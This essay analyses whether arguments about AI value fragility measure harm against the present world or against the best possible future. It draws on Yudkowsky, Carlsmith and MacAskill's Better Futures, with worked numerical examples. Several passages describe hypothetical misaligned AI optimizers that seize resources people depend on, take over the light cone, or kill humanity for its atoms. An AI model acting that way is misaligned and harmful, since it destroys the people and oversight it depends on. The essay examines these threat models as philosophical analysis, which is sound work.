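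The example of a future without subjective experience fits the absolute reading, because nobody is left for whom anything could be good. The boredom example is harder to classify. If trillions of minds repeated the same blissful experience, Yudkowsky would call that future dull, but to rank it below the present he would have to weigh today's variety and misery against all that bliss, which he doesn't do. His essay therefore leaves the baseline open, and a reader could easily switch from one baseline to another, though Yudkowsky himself does not.

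### From a small share to a harm

The switch would go like this:

1. An AI has a slightly wrong objective.
2. Maximizing it yields only a small share of the best possible value.
3. Losing most of the possible value is a catastrophe.
4. So people end up worse off than they are today.

Step 2 is a claim about regret, the loss against the optimum. Cross and colleagues' formal results on fragility also use this baseline. Whether the claim is true depends on the kind of mistake. In the ten-unit example, the proxy 1.1√x + √y overweights x by 10 percent. The optimizer then chooses about (5.5, 4.5), and regret is only 0.005. Doubling the weight on x leads to (8, 2), with a regret of 0.23. Leaving y out raises regret to 1.31. Yudkowsky's examples are all omissions, so they don't show that value is fragile when an objective includes everything and gets the weights slightly wrong.

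Step 3 is a decision about how to use a word. Step 4 doesn't follow from it, because the best possible value may be so high that a small share of it exceeds what people have now. In the example with a growing budget, the gain over the start and the regret both grow without limit. To reach step 4, the argument needs a further premise about the present.

One candidate is that the optimizer uses up what people now depend on. Suppose the ten units can also make paperclips, which nobody values, and people start at (2, 2) with six units idle. If an AI that maximizes paperclips can take everything, people are left with (0, 0), and their utility falls 2.83 below the start and 4.47 below the optimum. If the AI can take only the six idle units, people keep (2, 2). They lose nothing compared with the start, but they stay permanently 1.64 below the optimum. The loss compared with the start therefore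 comes entirely from the AI taking the four units people were already using.

The other candidate is that people now have plenty of the attributes the objective omits, and the optimizer would reduce those attributes to their minimum. This is close to Neth's condition of Actual Balance, and it fits Yudkowsky's examples well. Variety, contact with reality and consciousness are all common today, and many people would find a life that lacked even one of them hardly worth having, however much pleasure or discovery it contained.

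But an attribute that nobody maximizes doesn't always fall. One reader of the post *On the fragility of values* gave the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in huge amounts without trying to. Something people value could likewise survive as a by-product if it helps with the objective. For variety, Yudkowsky expects most maximizers to explore only as much as is efficient and then repeat the best option they have found. Some novelty would survive for a while, but much less than people want.

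The post concerns a different mistake, in which the AI has the right values plus a small extra goal. The extra goal can reduce utility by at most one unit, which the post assumes is a small loss by the standard of human values, so it concludes that such a world will be good. The ten-unit example shows how much the size of the extra goal matters. If the objective is √x + √y + √z, where z is the number of paperclips, the optimizer divides the units equally among the three. People get 3.65 units of utility, about halfway between what they get at (2, 2) and the optimum. If the extra goal is z instead of √z, each further paperclip adds as much to the objective as the last. The optimizer then leaves only a quarter of a unit each for x and y, and true utility falls to 1. An objective that includes every human value can therefore still leave people worse off than they were at (2, 2) if the added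 goal has no diminishing returns.

### No better than a random universe

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it is easy to take from Yudkowsky's work the lesson that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to "valueless/horrible places". The two words describe different levels of value, since a valueless place is no better than nothing, while a horrible one is worse than nothing and therefore worse than extinction.

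Carlsmith notes the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. But Yudkowsky sometimes makes a more general claim. He imagines an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and says that the value an AI creates "falls off rapidly" as the specification mutates. He is comparing that value with what the exact specification would have produced, so the baseline here is the optimum.

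The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law. He reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Among familiar options, the true utility function and the slightly wrong one are correlated.
2. An extreme optimizer searches a much larger space of options, in which the correlation breaks down.
3. In that larger space, a maximal score on the wrong function carries no information about true utility.
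4. The expected true utility of the result is therefore the average over the whole space.

The baseline in this argument is a state picked at random. In the ten-unit example, the average true utility of a random feasible state is 3.37. That is below start A, at 4.24, but above start B, at 2.83. So even if an optimizer does no better than chance, people may end up better off than they started, depending on their starting point and which states count as feasible.

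In the version that worries Yudkowsky, the possible states are all the arrangements of matter and energy in the light cone. Almost none of these contain anything alive, so a random one is far worse than today by most people's standards. The argument then does imply harm compared with the present, but only because it assumes the optimizer can rearrange everything, including the Earth. If laws or rival powers confined the optimizer to states in which people still live and govern themselves, the average value of those states might be quite high.

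Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. He says its supporters need to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down, and that the argument seems to prove too much, since people's values also differ from one another. Two classical utilitarians might want to fill the universe with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, and by this argument each would find the other's universe as worthless as paperclips. Carlsmith also has friends who would accept endless repetition, or pleasant experiences with no contact with reality. If Yudkowsky is right that these omissions destroy all value, and the friends would keep their views on reflection, then an optimal future for them would be worthless to Carlsmith.

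Carlsmith doesn't accept that most people are "paperclippers" to each other. He thinks "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", both in not killing everyone and in making the future, in Yudkowsky's phrase, a "Nice Place To Live". His stated baseline here is a universe of paperclips, which is a low bar. Not killing everyone is closer to a comparison with the present. A ruler could do that and create a pleasant future while still wasting most of what was possible. Carlsmith doesn't infer one comparison from another. He also suggests being wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by the universe they would create as an all-powerful dictator. People have never had to trust each other that much, partly because checks and balances keep them from having to find out what would happen.

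### When the prediction is extinction

Yudkowsky's later argument doesn't depend on switching baselines, because he predicts that misaligned AI will kill everyone. He and Nate Soares put the prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Extinction is far worse than the best possible future and, for nearly everyone, much worse than the present.

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky assumes that the AIs will be vastly more powerful than humans, who will have basically nothing to offer in trade and no way to protect themselves. On this view, the AIs might make deals with one another, but they would leave humans out and recycle them for their atoms. This supplies the premise that the optimizer uses up what people depend on. It follows that people would be worse off than today, and the argument doesn't need an estimate of how much of the best possible value survives.

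The prediction also doesn't require the objective to be only slightly wrong, since an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human values would have the same reason to take the atoms. Fragility matters for judging what comes afterwards. If humans died out but left wonderful successors, some people would consider that a good outcome. *Value is Fragile* argues that the successors wouldn't be wonderful, so we couldn't take comfort in thinking that an AI's civilization, however strange, would be valuable in its own way.

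Critics of this prediction mostly dispute how much power the AIs would have and how they would use it. Carlsmith mentions a debate about whether misaligned AIs might be nice enough to leave humans a tiny portion of the light cone. Even a tiny portion could be far more than people have now, so people who received it might be better off than today despite losing nearly everything that was possible.

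A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay similarly distinguishes a person's share of power from how well off that person is. Population growth adds people with different values, so it shrinks each person's share of power, but the commenter doubts that a selfish person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. By the same reasoning, adding AIs with different values need not make people worse off, although the commenter allows that warlike AIs, or AIs that formed a coalition against humans, could do so.

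The comparison with population growth is a good reply to anyone who infers harm from a falling share alone, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky. New people usually need the people already in the economy they join, while Yudkowsky assumes that AIs will not need anyone. The commenter agrees that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. The two therefore disagree about whether AIs will depend on people or care about them, and both can use the present as their baseline.

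Even extinction is a loss compared with today only if today's world is better than nothing. Most people assume it is, but negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering, may not. Carlsmith notes that they would choose nothingness if they optimized the universe as hard as they could.

### Lost potential as the chosen measure

Some writers deliberately use the best achievable future as their baseline. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A world that stayed as it is today, with no possibility of further improvement, could count as one, even though nobody would be worse off than now. The definition contains no comparison with the present, so it doesn't require a switch between baselines.

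MacAskill (2025) makes the baseline more precise in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organization Forethought. One essay, written with Fin Moorhouse, sets up a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future worth more than 0.9 is near-best, which they also call a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great".

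They use gambles to define the values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a best feasible future). A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. This gives a percentage of value a definite meaning, which it usually lacks because utility has no natural zero. A future's value is therefore 1 minus the risk of extinction at which a gamble on a best feasible future would be equally good. If the present world is worth 0.1, that risk is 90 percent.

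Many people would never take such a gamble, which may be a reason to think that a decent future is worth much more than 0.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious, since it implies that many futures that seem truly wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction. They add that a person could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to choose the gamble, because it imposes a great risk on other people.

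MacAskill separates the two comparisons, writing that the future could be "truly wonderful, compared to the current world, yet still fall radically short" of what is possible. He and Moorhouse also clarify the phrase "moral catastrophe", which they apply to the world today. They define it mainly as a large loss of value, and list many moral views, from environmentalism to conservative religion, on which today's world is a catastrophe. They add that they don't mean the present is worse than extinction on these views, or that the world has got worse over time.

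The word "catastrophe" could still badly mislead a reader who overlooks these definitions. A supplement to Forethought's *Better Futures* counts a future's value as near zero if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero on this scale, and proposes this cutoff as a way to make "no existential catastrophe" precise. The supplement notes that misaligned AI takeover is very unlikely, from many perspectives, to be worth literally zero.

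MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, among other moral views, a linear view on which value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. This is 20 million times smaller than the cutoff. An event that permanently confined humanity to the Milky Way would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone there flourished.

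| Future | Compared with today | Share of the best feasible value, on the linear view |
|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips | Worse | About 0 |
| An AI takes every other galaxy and leaves the Earth as it is | The same | About 0 |
| People live in abundance and freedom around the Sun and never go further | Much better | Less than one 20-billionth |
| An ideal society fills the Milky Way | Better still | One 20-billionth |
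| People reach a near-best future | Better still | More than 90% |

The first four rows all round to zero in the last column, so knowing that a future is worth about 0 percent of the best feasible one isn't enough to tell whether everyone in it is dead or living in paradise.

MacAskill uses the scale mainly to compare two ways of helping. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and the future would be worth 0.1 if it does. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. The second task is probably harder to make progress on, so MacAskill doesn't conclude that it should have priority.

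The choice of baseline does not affect this calculation, because each figure is a difference between two expected values. The baseline matters only when losses from it are given extra weight, as in Hippocratic utility. Suppose the continuation of today's world is worth 0.05, and losses below that level count ten times as much as gains above it. Removing the risk of extinction is then worth 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.5), or 0.11, and the ratio falls from 36 to about 6.5.

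### Better than today and still a great loss

The opposite mistake is to argue that because a future would be better than today, little could be wrong with it. For example, someone might answer the fragility argument by saying that an AI that learned human values from many examples would probably not forget something as basic as consciousness, and that a world run by it might look like a utopia to us. If this is right, it answers the fear of ending up worse off than now, but it doesn't show that the shortfall from the best future would be small.

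MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. MacAskill suggests that the difference between today and this utopia may be very small compared with the difference between the utopia and the best achievable future.

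They list many ways in which a rich and contented society could miss most of what is possible:

- It may be far too small, although nobody living in it would notice anything missing.
- It may treat digital minds as property. Even if these minds don't suffer, they could be much worse off than necessary.
- It may fill the world with blissful experiences when friendship and knowledge matter too, or pursue friendship and knowledge when only experience matters.
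- It may ban the most valuable goods because people think of them as unnatural.

These can't all be mistakes at once, because some are mistakes only if a particular moral theory is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable view, and don't say which theory is right.

They also offer a simple model of why one flaw could matter so much, in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value in that range, the expected product is about 0.03, whereas a future in the top 0.1 percent scores about 0.48.

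This model can also show when a flaw leaves people worse off than today. Suppose today's world scores 0.3 on each of five factors, for a product of 0.0024. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.03 on the fifth is worth 0.03, which is 3 percent of a perfect score but about 12 times the value of today's world. That future becomes worse than today only if the fifth factor falls below 0.0024. If the factor falls to zero, the future is worth nothing, as in Yudkowsky's examples. A low score on one factor is therefore enough to put the future far below the optimum, but the score must be very close to zero to make the future worse than the present.

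*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series, calls it a major mistake to leave out futures of negative value, which people could easily produce. The model multiplies positive factors, so no future in it is worse than extinction, and the most today's world can lose is its own small value. If negative values were allowed, the loss compared with today could be much larger. The critique adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ less than a near-best one. It is unclear whether this means a 10⁻²⁰ share of the near-best value. If it does, the figure is little evidence of harm, since today's world would presumably score low on the same factors.

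MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the feeling that utopia is within reach by comparing it to the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements in their lives. A world of abundance looks nearly perfect from the present, but people who reached it would reset their expectations and see how much better things could still be. The baseline shifts from today's world to the best imaginable future. This is a good reason to distrust a first impression that little is missing, but people who have reset their expectations may also underrate how much things have improved.

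How serious the shortfall is depends on whether value keeps growing with resources. On what MacAskill and Moorhouse call an "easygoing" view, common-sense utopia might already achieve most of what matters, so billions of further galaxies would add little. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such views are hard to construct. Many bounded views, for example, add up good and bad things separately, and let the good approach a ceiling while the bad has no meaningful limit. On a natural model of this kind, a future fails to be mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is more forgiving, but they think it has serious problems of its own. Anyone who rejects their arguments can consistently hold that a wonderful future would be nearly as good as the best one, but they would need a theory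 of value to support this, because a comparison with today would not be enough.

The shortfall matters most when people can't correct it later. A society that reached common-sense utopia and kept its options open could keep improving, so its distance from the best future would be temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the first settlers of space might capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that a bad division of those resources could last. People deciding whether to accept a good but permanent arrangement would therefore need to compare it with both the status quo and the best future.
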